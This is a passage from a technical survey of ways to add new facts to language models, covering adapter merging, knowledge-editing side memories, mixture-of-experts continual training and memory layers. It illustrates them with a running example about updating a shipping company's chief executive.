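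A model that reproduces a text perfectly may still be unable to answer questions about it. The first cartridges, for example, could recite a document but do little else with it. Devine and colleagues did not test question answering, and they present the Internalizer as a basis for further training. A follow-up, *Microfitting* (2026), first trains the Internalizer on simple questions about artificial business documents, then uses its adapters as the starting point for training on each document.

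Accuracy also fell as documents got longer. On documents like those used in training, it dropped from 92.6% at 256 tokens to 80.2% at 4,096. At 8,192 tokens it was 67.6%, only 3 points better than with no adapter, and at 16,384 it was 24.6%, far worse than with no adapter. Concatenation evidently stopped working when there were more adapters than the hypernetwork had produced in training.

### Why generated adapters resemble one another

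If the analysts generate an adapter for every report, the number of stored adapters keeps growing. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could instead combine many documents into one adapter of fixed size.

They first compared the adapters for 500 SQuAD passages. For each passage, they joined all the weight changes into one long vector, then measured the cosine of the angle between the vectors for different passages. A cosine of 1 means two adapters change the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated.

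| Adapters | Average cosine | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 0.888 | 209.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.144 | 30.2 |
| Trained separately on each passage | 0.001 to 0.025 | 3.5 to 8.5 |

Separately trained adapters can meet their training objectives in many different ways. Generated adapters all come from the same network, which can build into each one whatever helps with every passage, such as a way of answering questions. The Internalizer's extra block for every document has this purpose.

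This makes merging difficult for the same reason as with Parametric RAG's adapters: each one contains a common part T besides the part Kᵢ with its passage's facts. If all these parts are at right angles to one another and every Kᵢ has the same length, the cosine between two adapters is

‖T‖² / (‖T‖² + ‖K‖²).

A cosine of 0.888 then means that the common part accounts for 89% of the adapter's squared length and the passage's own facts for 11%. Averaging ten adapters keeps the common part from growing tenfold, but it also reduces each passage's facts to a tenth of their strength.

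### Merging latents

Yang and colleagues therefore merge the latents before the hypernetwork turns them into weights. For SHINE, these are the vectors saved at the 148 positions. If zᵢ is the latent for document i at one such position, the method first computes the average of the N documents,

m = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ.

A small Transformer then looks at all N latents together and produces a correction Δ. The merged latent is

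z = m + g·s·Δ,

where s scales Δ to the same size as m, and g is a learned number that starts at 0.1. The frozen hypernetwork turns z into one rank-8 adapter. The order of the documents makes no difference.

Training used sets of two to five SQuAD passages, with one question about each passage. The teacher was the model with only the adapter for the passage the question was about, and the student was the model with the merged adapter. The table gives F1 scores on new sets of passages. The oracle condition, which used each passage's own adapter, scored 66.8 for Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 for SHINE.

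| Method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE: 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaging the adapters, then compressing to rank 8 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| Averaging the latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

(In another table, the SHINE scores for Latent Merger with 5 and 10 passages are 40.6 and 32.3.) Latent Merger was the best method at every size, but most of the adapters' benefit was gone by ten passages. Adding SHINE's adapters together ruined the model's answers with as few as five passages, as one would expect if the part they have in common dominates.

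On MS MARCO, merging ten adapters instead of keeping them separate also lowered Doc-to-LoRA's score from 42.2 to 22.2 and SHINE's from 38.1 to 25.8. Doc-to-LoRA's score also fell steadily on Mistral 7B and Qwen3-4B as more adapters were merged. A version of Latent Merger trained partly on questions that combine facts from two documents answered 42% of such questions correctly, compared with 36% for averaging the latents.

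An extended test on SQuAD went up to 50 passages.

| Condition | Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma-2-2B | SHINE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| Each passage's own adapter | 68.0 | 54.8 |
| 20 passages merged | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| 50 passages merged | 13.0 | 21.5 |

With 50 passages, Doc-to-LoRA kept 4% of the improvement that separate adapters gave. SHINE appears to have kept a third, but that may come mostly from a learned way of answering rather than from facts in the passages. Liu and colleagues measured 22.0 on SQuAD for the same Qwen model with no passage and no adapter, presumably with a prompt that produced shorter answers. SHINE's merged adapter shows no sign of having kept any facts when its score is compared with that one.

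Yang and colleagues suggest that a single adapter of fixed rank may run out of capacity, but raw storage is unlikely to be the problem at this scale. At 2 bits per parameter, Doc-to-LoRA's adapter could hold about 600 kB, while 50 SQuAD paragraphs are well under 100 kB. It seems more likely that merging weakens or mixes up the facts, or that the hypernetwork cannot use the available space well. Training on more than five passages at a time might help, as training with more distractors helped cartridges.

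The passages in these sets were also chosen at random, so they mostly covered different subjects. Reports from 200 shipping companies would be harder to keep apart. Yang and colleagues did not test passages that contradict each other, as Tarnholm's two reports do. They also warn that merging may make it harder to remove a particular source. The analysts could withdraw the revenue figure on Friday by merging all the reports except Monday's again, but only if they had kept the latents or text of those reports.

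## Experts added for streams of single corrections

The analysts could break each report into single facts and store every change as a separate correction, instead of merging whole reports. The goal of research on knowledge editing is to change a model's answer about one such fact, for example who runs Tarnholm, without changing its other answers.

Some editing methods write each correction into the model's own weights. ROME, for example, finds the feed-forward layer that seems to hold a fact and changes that layer's weights. This works for one edit but not for a stream of them. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ROME on Llama 2 7B with zsRE, a set of short factual questions and paraphrases. Reliability fell from 0.85 after one edit to 0.01 after 1,000 edits in a row, and locality fell from 0.99 to zero.

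Methods for long streams therefore mostly keep the model frozen. They store corrections in a side memory and use a scope test to decide whether an input concerns an edited fact. If f is the original model, the edited model should return

- the new answer y, if x asks about an edited fact
- f(x), for any other input x.

RECIPE, which retrieves a prompt for each edited fact, also uses this design. Mistakes in the scope test are serious because a wrong match, like a faulty adapter, changes the model's computation itself.

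### GRACE: a codebook with distances

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attached a codebook to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the vector that enters the layer at the last token of the edited question
- a value, which is a vector that training adjusts until the model gives the new answer
- a radius, which sets how close another question must be to count as a match.

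For each new question, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance to that key is less than the key's radius, the key's value replaces the layer's output at the last token. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

Suppose the analysts enter Tuesday's change as an edit to "Who is Tarnholm's chief executive?", with a radius of 1. Vectors with two entries are enough to show the problem, though real ones have thousands.

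| Question | Vector | Distance from the key | Answer with GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Tarnholm's chief executive? | (2, 1) | 0 | Ines Falk |
| Who is Tarnholm's finance chief? | (2.4, 1.3) | 0.5 | Ines Falk (wrong) |
| Who runs the shipping firm Tarnholm these days? | (3.2, 1.5) | 1.3 | Piet Aalders (outdated) |
| What is Tarnholm's founding year? | (1, 2) | 1.41 | The founding year |

The paraphrase falls outside the radius, and the unrelated question about the finance chief falls inside it. No single radius can correct both errors, because the question is closer to the key than the paraphrase is.

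GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. If a new edit is near an old one and has the same answer, GRACE increases the old radius by the default amount. If the answers differ, it creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Adding the paraphrase as another edit would raise the radius from 1 to 2, which would also cover the question about the founding year. Correcting the answer about the finance chief instead would shrink both radii to 0.25 and leave the paraphrase outside.

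After 1,000 edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights, GRACE still had an F1 score of 0.96 on those edits, and the score on the model's original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. In a separate speed test with about 5,000 edits, the model ran 1.32 times slower than without GRACE, and the delay did not increase as the codebook grew.

GRACE handled paraphrases far worse on Llama 2 7B. In the WISE experiments, its reliability was 0.93 after 1,000 edits, but its generality, measured on paraphrases, was 0.08. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing the vectors of single tokens is a poor way to measure similarity in meaning. Some paraphrases probably also matched the wrong edit. If they had all fallen outside every radius, GRACE should have scored about 0.36 on them, which was the unedited model's score on the edited questions.

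GRACE makes Friday's withdrawal easy, because the analysts can delete one entry without affecting the rest. But Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in isolation. Entering Falk as chief executive does not teach the model that Aalders is now the previous one.

### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

WISE stores its edits in weights. It copies the matrix V of one feed-forward layer, in the later part of the model, and trains only the copy, V′. If a(x) is the vector that the layer multiplies by this matrix, the scope test computes

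Δ(x) = ‖a(x)(V′ − V)‖,

the size of the change that the copy would make. LAG chooses adapters by the same kind of quantity, but WISE also trains the copy to make Δ large for edited questions and small for unrelated text. The threshold is the lowest Δ among the edits. Inputs above it use the copy and all others use the original matrix.

This training involves a trade-off. Without it, reliability after 1,000 edits was higher (0.84 instead of 0.77), but locality was 0.72 instead of 1.00.

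To limit interference, WISE divides the edits into groups, lets each group change a random part of the matrix, and merges the results with TIES. Another version keeps several copies of the matrix and uses the one with the largest Δ. After 3,000 edits, this version's average over reliability, generality and locality was 0.73, and oracle routing raised it to 0.82. Locality was perfect in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from reliability and generality, the two scores for edited facts, which averaged about 0.60 with the real router and 0.73 with the oracle.

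Paraphrases are also an easy test of whether a model can use a fact. Wang and colleagues made 75 edits to GPT-J about people and things that had emerged since 2019. Reliability was 0.96, but the score on more natural text about the same subjects was only 0.37, up from 0.21 before editing.

### MEMoE and LEMoE: experts for batches of edits

*MEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) adds several experts beside one frozen feed-forward layer. The router reads each token together with the embeddings of named entities in the question, so questions about Tarnholm should reach the same expert. On Llama 2 7B, MEMoE scored 1.00 for reliability and 0.90 for generality when the model received 30 edits at once and was then reset. After 1,000 edits in batches of ten, without resets, it scored 0.70 for reliability and 0.43 for generality.

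In a follow-up, *LEMoE*, Wang and Li (2024) looked for the cause by testing an ordinary mixture-of-experts add-on after each batch of edits. Reliability on the latest batch was nearly perfect every time, but after all 100 batches, overall reliability was only about 0.6, and some of the earliest edits scored close to zero. The router often sent a question to a different expert in testing than in training. Shuffling the same 100 edits also moved the score anywhere from 30 to 90 points out of 100.

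LEMoE makes three changes:

1. Each batch gets a new expert, and the earlier experts stay frozen.
2. Each expert has a key vector. The router averages the embeddings of the whole question, passes the result through a small network, and compares it with the keys. It does this in the same way in training and in use.
3. A clustering program groups similar edits into the same batch.

After 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.80 and generality was 0.60. A separate run without clustering scored 0.78 for reliability and 0.55 for generality, compared with 0.82 and 0.59 for the full method. The scores without clustering are the fairer guide for a news feed, because clustering requires all the edits in advance and news arrives over time.

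These 1,000 edits also came in five batches of 200, because the researchers' hardware could hold only five experts. The analysts would reach that number in the first week if they added an expert every day. Freezing the experts protects what they hold, but the router's small network keeps training, so it can still send old questions to the wrong expert.

### ELDER and UniAdapt: routing by the whole question

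*ELDER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed set of adapters instead of adding modules for new edits. Each of six layers has four LoRA adapters, and a router picks two per layer for the whole question. Training assigns each edit a random combination of adapters and teaches the router to choose the same combination for the edit's paraphrases. ELDER writes each combination as a 24-digit binary code. It treats a new question as covered by an edit if the question's code differs from that of some stored edit in fewer than 12 places.

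On Llama 2 7B, ELDER had a reliability of 0.94 and a generality of 0.90 after 1,000 edits, and it continued to do well up to 4,000 edits without adding parameters. However, the scope test looks too permissive. These settings allow 6⁶ = 46,656 codes, and each code is within the threshold of about 36% of them. With 1,000 randomly assigned codes in the store, almost every question would match at least one.

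Yet Li and colleagues report that the model's average score on eight general tasks hardly changed, from 32.1 before editing to 32.3 after. Perhaps the codes cluster together in practice, or the adapters have little effect on those tasks. As with Poly-PRAG, sharing adapters makes it hard to delete a single fact.

The scope test in *UniAdapt* (2024) is essentially a RAG search. A separate embedding model turns every edited question into a vector, and the system divides these vectors into groups, one for each expert. A new question goes to the expert whose group contains the closest match. If no match is close enough, the model runs without an expert.

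The table compares the methods on zsRE with Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives reliability, then generality. The WISE scores for 3,000 and 6,000 edits come from the UniAdapt experiments.

| Method | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 3,000 edits | 6,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.96 / 0.15 | 0.93 / 0.08 | 0.96 / 0.03 | – |
| WISE | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
| MEMoE | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.70 / 0.43 | – | – |
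| LEMoE | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.48 | – |
| ELDER | – | 0.94 / 0.90 | – | – |
| UniAdapt | – | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Differences in batch size and implementation make close comparisons unreliable, but UniAdapt's performance clearly fell much less than WISE's as edits accumulated. This suggests that a good search over the text of past edits works better as a router than the model's internal activity. However, a system that has already found the right edit by searching text could simply put that edit in the prompt, and the UniAdapt experiments did not compare UniAdapt with this approach.

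UniAdapt did worse on CounterFact's contradictory facts, with a generality of 0.57 after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.80 on zsRE.

### When the same answer changes again

Most of these tests edit each fact once. *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the answers to 125 questions eight times each, also for a total of 1,000 edits. It used GPT-4o to invent the alternative answers and scored only the latest answer to each question. The table gives reliability on Llama 2 7B.

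| Method | 1,000 questions, one edit each | 125 questions, eight edits each |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| WISE, one merged copy | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| WISE, several copies | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Mixture-of-Knowledge-Experts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

GRACE collapses because, when two nearby edits have different answers, it sets both radii to half the distance between their keys. A second correction to the same question has the same key as the first, so both radii become zero. No question can be closer to the key than that, so neither entry ever applies. If Falk left in November and the analysts entered a successor, the model would go back to naming Aalders.

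When WISE uses several copies, the old and new answers to a question can end up in different copies, and the router may choose the one with the old answer.

Mixture-of-Knowledge-Experts tries to send all corrections of the same fact to the same expert, so that the new answer overwrites the old one. Before training on an edit, it measures how strongly each expert responds to the edit's question compared with an unrelated question. The edit goes to the expert with the strongest relative response, or to a random expert if none responds strongly enough. A separate router then learns that assignment for later use. An additional penalty applies when an expert responds to questions assigned to another expert.

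This seems to be the right approach to Tuesday's change, but the test is easier than it looks. After eight rounds, the model has to know only 125 current answers, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary test. That makes WISE's decline more worrying and the small gain for Mixture-of-Knowledge-Experts less impressive. With 250 questions and 2,000 edits, the new method's reliability fell to 0.75. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that performance can drop substantially after a very large number of edits, and that the method struggles with questions that combine facts.

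### WikiBigEdit: half a million changes

If 200 companies each had five changes a week, the analysts' feed would produce 6,000 edits in six weeks and 52,000 in a year. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, with 506,035 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024, in eight batches of about 27,000 to 122,000.

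As in *TemporalWiki*, a program finds new or changed facts by comparing copies of Wikidata. Language models turn these facts into questions, rephrase the questions, and write versions in the voice of characters such as a detective or a pirate. Some further questions test locality, and others combine two changed facts. A question combining two facts would, for example, ask who manufactures the product that podcasts are named after, without mentioning the iPod.

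The changes are real edits to a database, but many don't reflect recent changes in the world. One question is about who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, the 11th-century scholar. The program also drops cases where a subject and relation have several answers. WikiBigEdit is therefore a better test of handling many edits than of replacing outdated facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

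Thede and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Methods that edit the model's weights directly, including ROME and MEMIT, broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy on Llama 2 fell to that of the unedited model over the first 10,000 edits. At the analysts' rate of 1,000 edits a week, 10,000 edits would take about ten weeks.

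### Retrieval and plain fine-tuning on the same stream

For RAG, Thede and colleagues stored every edit as a question with its answer and gave the model the two closest matches for each new question. RAG did far better than every editing method. It was nearly perfect on the edited questions, scored 79% on rephrased ones and 66% on those in a character's voice, and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. Answering took at most twice as long, even with all half a million edits stored.

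The near-perfect score means little, because the store contained the test questions with their answers. The scores on reworded questions are more informative, but they still depend on a store of neat question-and-answer pairs. A search through company reports would have to find the fact in a longer passage. Although RAG doesn't overwrite old facts, its accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches fell as the store grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries.

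RAG had a bigger weakness on questions that combine two facts, where it scored hardly better than the unedited model. The search found both facts for only 10% of these questions, probably because the question leaves out the item that links them. Even when both facts were in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

Thede and colleagues also tested plain fine-tuning for comparison, training a small LoRA adapter of rank 4 on each batch in turn, with no router or scope test. It learned well for about the first 100,000 edits, then gradually declined to the level of the unedited model or below. Averaging the adapter's weights with earlier ones after each batch slowed learning at first, but this version overtook ordinary fine-tuning after about 100,000 edits. It forgot little, and training on new batches sometimes improved answers about old ones. Adapters of higher rank were unstable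 and failed completely on Mistral.

Across the whole stream, fine-tuning with averaging did better than the specialized editing methods on every measure and added no overhead when the model answers. It still scored far below RAG on everything except questions that combine facts.

These results are strong evidence against editing weights directly and against WISE at this scale. They are weaker evidence against side memories in general, since WISE was the only one in the main comparison. UniAdapt might hold up better because its router searches text much as this RAG system does, but its longest test covered about 1% as many edits.

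## Experts and memory layers trained on new text

Correction stores take in one fact at a time. The analysts could instead collect several months of reports and train a large module on all of them, much as developers continue a model's original training on new text. Each update would take far more computation, but the module might learn the subject as a whole and not just a list of answers.

### Experts for whole domains

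DEMix, an early design of this kind, has no trained router. Its developers labelled each training document with its source, such as scientific papers or court opinions, and gave each source its own expert in the feed-forward parts. For text without a label, the model estimates the probability of each domain D from the words x it has read so far, using Bayes' rule,

p(D | x) ∝ p(x | D) · p(D),

and weights the experts' outputs by these probabilities.

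To add a domain, DEMix-DAPT finds the existing expert that best fits a sample of the new text, copies it, and trains only the copy. In *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models*, Gururangan (2024) adapted small models to COVID-19 research papers and old books. Ordinary continued training made the models worse at predicting text from their original domains. DEMix-DAPT avoided this, and it predicted the papers better than ordinary training did and the books nearly as well.

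The method needs labels, which the analysts have, since every report names a company and a date. But *DEMix Layers* (2021) tested a few large domains, and notes that a collection with many small ones may need some way of grouping them. The analysts may therefore need to group their two hundred companies, which have a few reports each.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) kept a trained router in *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*. They trained their model, Lifelong-MoE, first on English web pages, then on text in other languages, then on online conversations. For each new collection, they added experts and the matching rows of the router, starting both as copies of old ones because random starting values worked badly. They froze the old experts and rows. They continued training the attention layers, since every collection uses them, and added a KL penalty to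 keep the model's predictions close to those of its earlier version.

Lifelong-MoE did better than earlier continual-learning methods on 19 language tasks. However, its three text collections differ in language and style, and none corrects a fact in an earlier one. They test whether a model keeps broad abilities, such as translation.

### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tested separately trained experts on a much larger scale. They wanted organizations to be able to contribute private text to a model without sharing it:

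1. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text.
2. For each private collection, they built a model with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward parts. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention layers, and the other trains on the collection.
3. The new expert also gets its own row in the router. The row starts as the average embedding of some of the collection's documents and trains along with the expert.
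4. To combine the experts, a program stacks their rows into one router matrix. No joint training is necessary.

Training each expert alongside the same frozen public expert lets the experts work together later, even though they were never trained with one another. In a test with three added experts, the average score was 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it, only slightly above the public model's 36.9.

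The full version has seven added experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses four of its eight experts for each token. Its average score over 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining models. (The paper's headline figure is a 41% improvement, but these averages give 24%.)

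FlexOlmo also makes deletion exact. Only the news expert was trained on the news collection, so removing that expert removes everything the model learned from it. This removal lowered the score for writing news articles and barely affected other tasks. But when an expert covers many reports, removing it to withdraw one revenue figure would also remove what it learned from all the other reports.

The scale is also wrong for a company feed. If 200 companies each produced one 3,800-token report a week, the feed would grow by 760,000 tokens a week and take more than a thousand years to reach 50 billion. Each added expert has over 4 billion weights, so adding one every week would add more than 200 billion weights a year.

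The tests provide little evidence about whether the experts learn particular facts. A language model judged the quality of the news articles, and most other tasks measured general knowledge or skill. Shi and colleagues also tested how much training text someone could extract from the mathematics expert. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document, FlexOlmo reproduced most of the continuation for only 0.7% of documents in ten attempts each, even though the expert had trained on that collection three times. This is reassuring for the owners of private text, but for the analysts it is a hint that a figure stated once in a large collection may not be recoverable from the model.

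### Experts for periods of time

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided text by date, which is closer to what a feed requires. They trained six separate language models of 480 million weights, each on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, the system ignores every model trained on later text and mixes the predictions of the others:

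P(next token) = Σₖ gₖPₖ(next token),

where the weights gₖ sum to one. They can be equal or come from a trained router.

This suits questions about the past. If someone asks who ran Tarnholm last year, the system leaves out every expert that could have learned about Falk. But for a question about today, all the experts take part. If five older experts each give "Aalders" a probability of 0.6 and the newest gives "Falk" 0.9, a mixture with equal weights gives Aalders 0.50 and Falk 0.15. The analysts could use only the newest expert, but it would lack older facts that are still true.

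On about 10,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the year, TiMoE made up to 15% fewer errors that involved knowledge from the future. On eight general tests it averaged 49.6%, about the same as its best single expert, while a model trained on all the text averaged 52.5%. Each expert learns from only part of the text, and mixing their predictions did not make up for that.

### Why a new expert can redirect old inputs

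Freezing the old experts and the old rows of the router is not enough to preserve the model's behaviour. For example, suppose a router keeps the two experts with the highest scores, and a token in a question about Tarnholm's founding year has these scores:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | New expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Weight before the addition | 0.69 | 0.31 | – |
| Weight after the addition | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |

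The two old experts and their scores have not changed. But the new expert, trained on this month's shipping reports, scores high on the name Tarnholm, so it displaces expert 2 from the top two and gets most of the weight. Its router row was trained only on new text, so nothing in that training kept its score low for old questions.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this routing drift in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* and argue that existing methods often overlook it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also report in *On Token's Dilemma* that models for images and text forget even when their old experts stay frozen.

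FlexOlmo has a partial remedy. Each new expert trains against the public expert alone, so its score may be too high when it competes with six others. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number to the score. Without this correction, the average in the smaller test fell from 46.7 to 45.8. *LEGO*, a method from ICML 2026, instead pushes the router during training to send text from the new domain to the new experts, and keeps the existing experts' weights close to their earlier values. It improved the balance between learning and forgetting in every experiment its summary mentions. For the analysts, though, new and old text come from the same domain, so Tuesday's announcement and a question about Tarnholm's founding year would give the router very similar inputs.

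### When to stop training the router

Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, studied a case simple enough for proofs. There are N tasks and M experts. In each round, one task arrives at random with a small set of examples. Each task n is a linear regression,

y = Xᵀwₙ,

with a fixed correct answer wₙ. One example in each set contains a signal that is unique to the task, and the rest are noise. The router computes a linear score for each expert, adds a little random noise, and sends the whole task to the expert with the highest result. That expert then makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the examples exactly.

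Li and colleagues prove that when there are more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task and stops changing after about M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. The router should stop training soon afterwards, because otherwise the scores of experts for different tasks move closer together until the router can no longer separate them.

The number σ, which is below 1, measures how much the tasks' correct answers differ. At first, the scores of experts for different tasks differ by about σ^0.75. With further training, this gap shrinks to about σ^1.75 or less, while the added noise can be as large as about σ^1.25. If σ is 0.1 and the unknown constants are all 1, the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.02 and the noise can reach 0.06. Tasks are then assigned to experts by chance, and experts start to overwrite what they have learned. The proposed algorithm stops training the router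 once every expert's score has come close to the chosen expert's score in at least one round.

If the router stops in time, average forgetting after round t is

F_t = F_T · (T − 1)/(t − 1),

where T is the round by which the experts have settled. With ten experts and η = 0.5, T is 20, so by round 1,000 average forgetting has fallen to 2% of its level in round 20. No new forgetting occurs, and the early losses count for less as more rounds go by.

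The proof of this formula requires on the order of N ln N experts, which would be about 1,000 for 200 companies if each is treated as one task. A more serious obstacle is that the theory assumes a task has the same correct answer whenever it returns, whereas in the feed the correct answer to a question about Tarnholm's chief executive changes. The theory also fixes the number of experts at the start. It supports freezing a router that works, but it gives no rule for setting the router's row for an expert that the analysts add next month.

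Stopping the router's training early also worked better in experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, so the result seems to extend somewhat beyond linear models.

### A layer with a million slots

A memory layer can be thought of as a mixture of very many tiny experts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, and the value is a list of 1,024 numbers. For a token's vector x, the layer computes a query q and finds the 32 slots whose keys have the largest dot products with q. It then averages their values, giving closer matches more weight, as in attention. The layer does this four times in parallel with different queries, then scales the result according to x.

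Comparing q with a million keys for every token would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves, with 1,000 possible first halves and 1,000 second halves. A key's score is the sum of the scores of its halves. The layer scores all 2,000 halves, keeps the best 32 of each kind, and checks only their 1,024 combinations.

The values alone hold about a billion weights, but each lookup uses only 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 of them. The feed-forward part that the table replaced used all 50 million of its weights for every token. Training on a new fact can therefore leave nearly all of the memory unchanged.

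### Updating only the unusual slots

Some slots help with nearly all text, for example with grammar, and changing these would damage everything else. Lin and colleagues choose which slots to train with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that are characteristic of a document. They first record which slots the model uses on 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. For a new batch, the score of slot i is

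(c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) · ln(1,001 / (b(i) + 1)),

where c(i) is the number of times the new batch uses the slot, and b(i) is the number of ordinary batches that use it.

Suppose a batch about Tarnholm makes 100,000 lookups. One slot accounts for 500 of them but also appears in 900 of the ordinary batches, so its score is 0.005 × ln(1,001/901) ≈ 0.0005. A second slot accounts for 100 lookups but appears in only four ordinary batches, so its score is 0.001 × ln(1,001/5) ≈ 0.0053, ten times as high. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, though all the others still contribute to the model's output.

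This also avoids routing drift. The keys and everything before the memory layer stay frozen, so the same text leads to the same slots after every update.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with a batch of paraphrases for each fact and 500 trainable slots per batch. The model's F1 score on Natural Questions, a separate set of general questions, then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

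The percentages are large partly because the models without a memory layer started with an F1 score of only about 0.14 on Natural Questions. The methods also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Sparse memory fine-tuning used a simpler optimizer that suited it better, but it still forgot less than LoRA and full fine-tuning when all three used the same standard one. When LoRA and full fine-tuning used the simpler optimizer, they learned less and still lost much of their score on the general questions.

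A second test trained the model on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, one at a time, using many rewordings of each. The best versions of LoRA and full fine-tuning taught the model as much as the sparse method did but again caused more forgetting.

The paraphrases of a typical fact shared between 100 and 500 slots with the test question. For some questions, the model could answer after changes to only 25 slots. Training every slot that a batch used produced about the same learning as training only the selected slots, but more forgetting. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds a second way to score slots, based on KL divergence.

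This is the most promising way so far to write facts into shared weights, but a thousand facts is about one week of the analysts' feed. A thousand updates of 500 slots each make half a million changes in a table of a million slots. Over a year, later facts would have to reuse the slots of earlier ones, and nobody has reported how well the method works when they do.

Deleting a fact is also awkward. The analysts could save the old values of the slots that Monday's report changed and restore them on Friday, but this would also undo part of any later update to the same slots. Lin and colleagues describe RAG as the natural solution for facts today. They hope that sparse updates will eventually help models learn skills, such as better coding, where retrieval is harder to use.

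### Networks that imitate a search

Another line of research starts from retrieval and tries to remove the search. In kNN-LM, a method from 2020, a language model reads a collection of text and a program stores one entry for every token. The key is the model's internal vector for the preceding text, and the content is the token that came next. When the model later writes an answer, it looks up the nearest keys at every step, turns their distances into probabilities, and mixes these with its own:

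p = (1 − λ)·p_model + λ·p_search.

If the store contains the sentence "Tarnholm's chief executive is Ines Falk", text similar to "Tarnholm's chief executive is" will find the entry for "Ines". kNN-MoE uses this kind of lookup to choose experts.

Writing or deleting a fact requires changing only its entries, but the store is far larger than the text. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of an entry as 8,196 bytes for a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. A 3,800-token report would take 31 MB, about two thousand times as much as its text.

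MLP Memory, from 2025, replaces the store with a network. The developer runs all the searches in advance and trains the network to predict their results from the model's internal vector. When the model is in use, it mixes the network's predictions with its own instead of searching.

The largest test of this idea, *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), trained memories of up to 6.9 billion weights and computed search results for 207 billion tokens. Memories of 1.7 billion weights raised the average score of Qwen3 models on biology, law and finance by more than 9 points at every model size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. These scores measure knowledge of a field rather than of recent news.

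These networks don't store information in separate entries. kNN-LM keeps the word "Ines" in one place, next to the key that finds it, while MLP Memory spreads the same information over weights that also encode millions of other search results. To replace Aalders with Falk, the developer has to change the collection, compute new search results and train the network again.

### ResMem

Han and colleagues found another problem with training a network to imitate a search. The search usually gives nearly all the probability to one token, and a network that learns to do the same can override the model's correct answers. In their Wikipedia sample, the search gave one token a probability of at least 95% at 87% of positions, while the model did so at only 22%.

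Their method, ResMem, uses a different teacher. The teacher is the language model itself, which reads related passages found by BM25 before it predicts a piece of Wikipedia text. The student is the same model without the passages, plus a memory network with 1.54 billion weights. The memory adds a correction s to the model's scores z for the next token, and training brings softmax(z + s) close to the teacher's probabilities. Where the model's prediction is already right, the memory has nothing to learn. In use, the system adds only a fraction of the correction.

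On 38,627 questions from five datasets, ResMem raised the mean F1 score of Mistral 7B from 32.83 to 34.48, compared with 33.7 for MLP Memory. In a separate count of exact answers, ResMem corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong, while MLP Memory corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. On a small part of Wikipedia, ResMem cut the storage needed for training from 602 to 32 GiB because it stores text instead of internal vectors.

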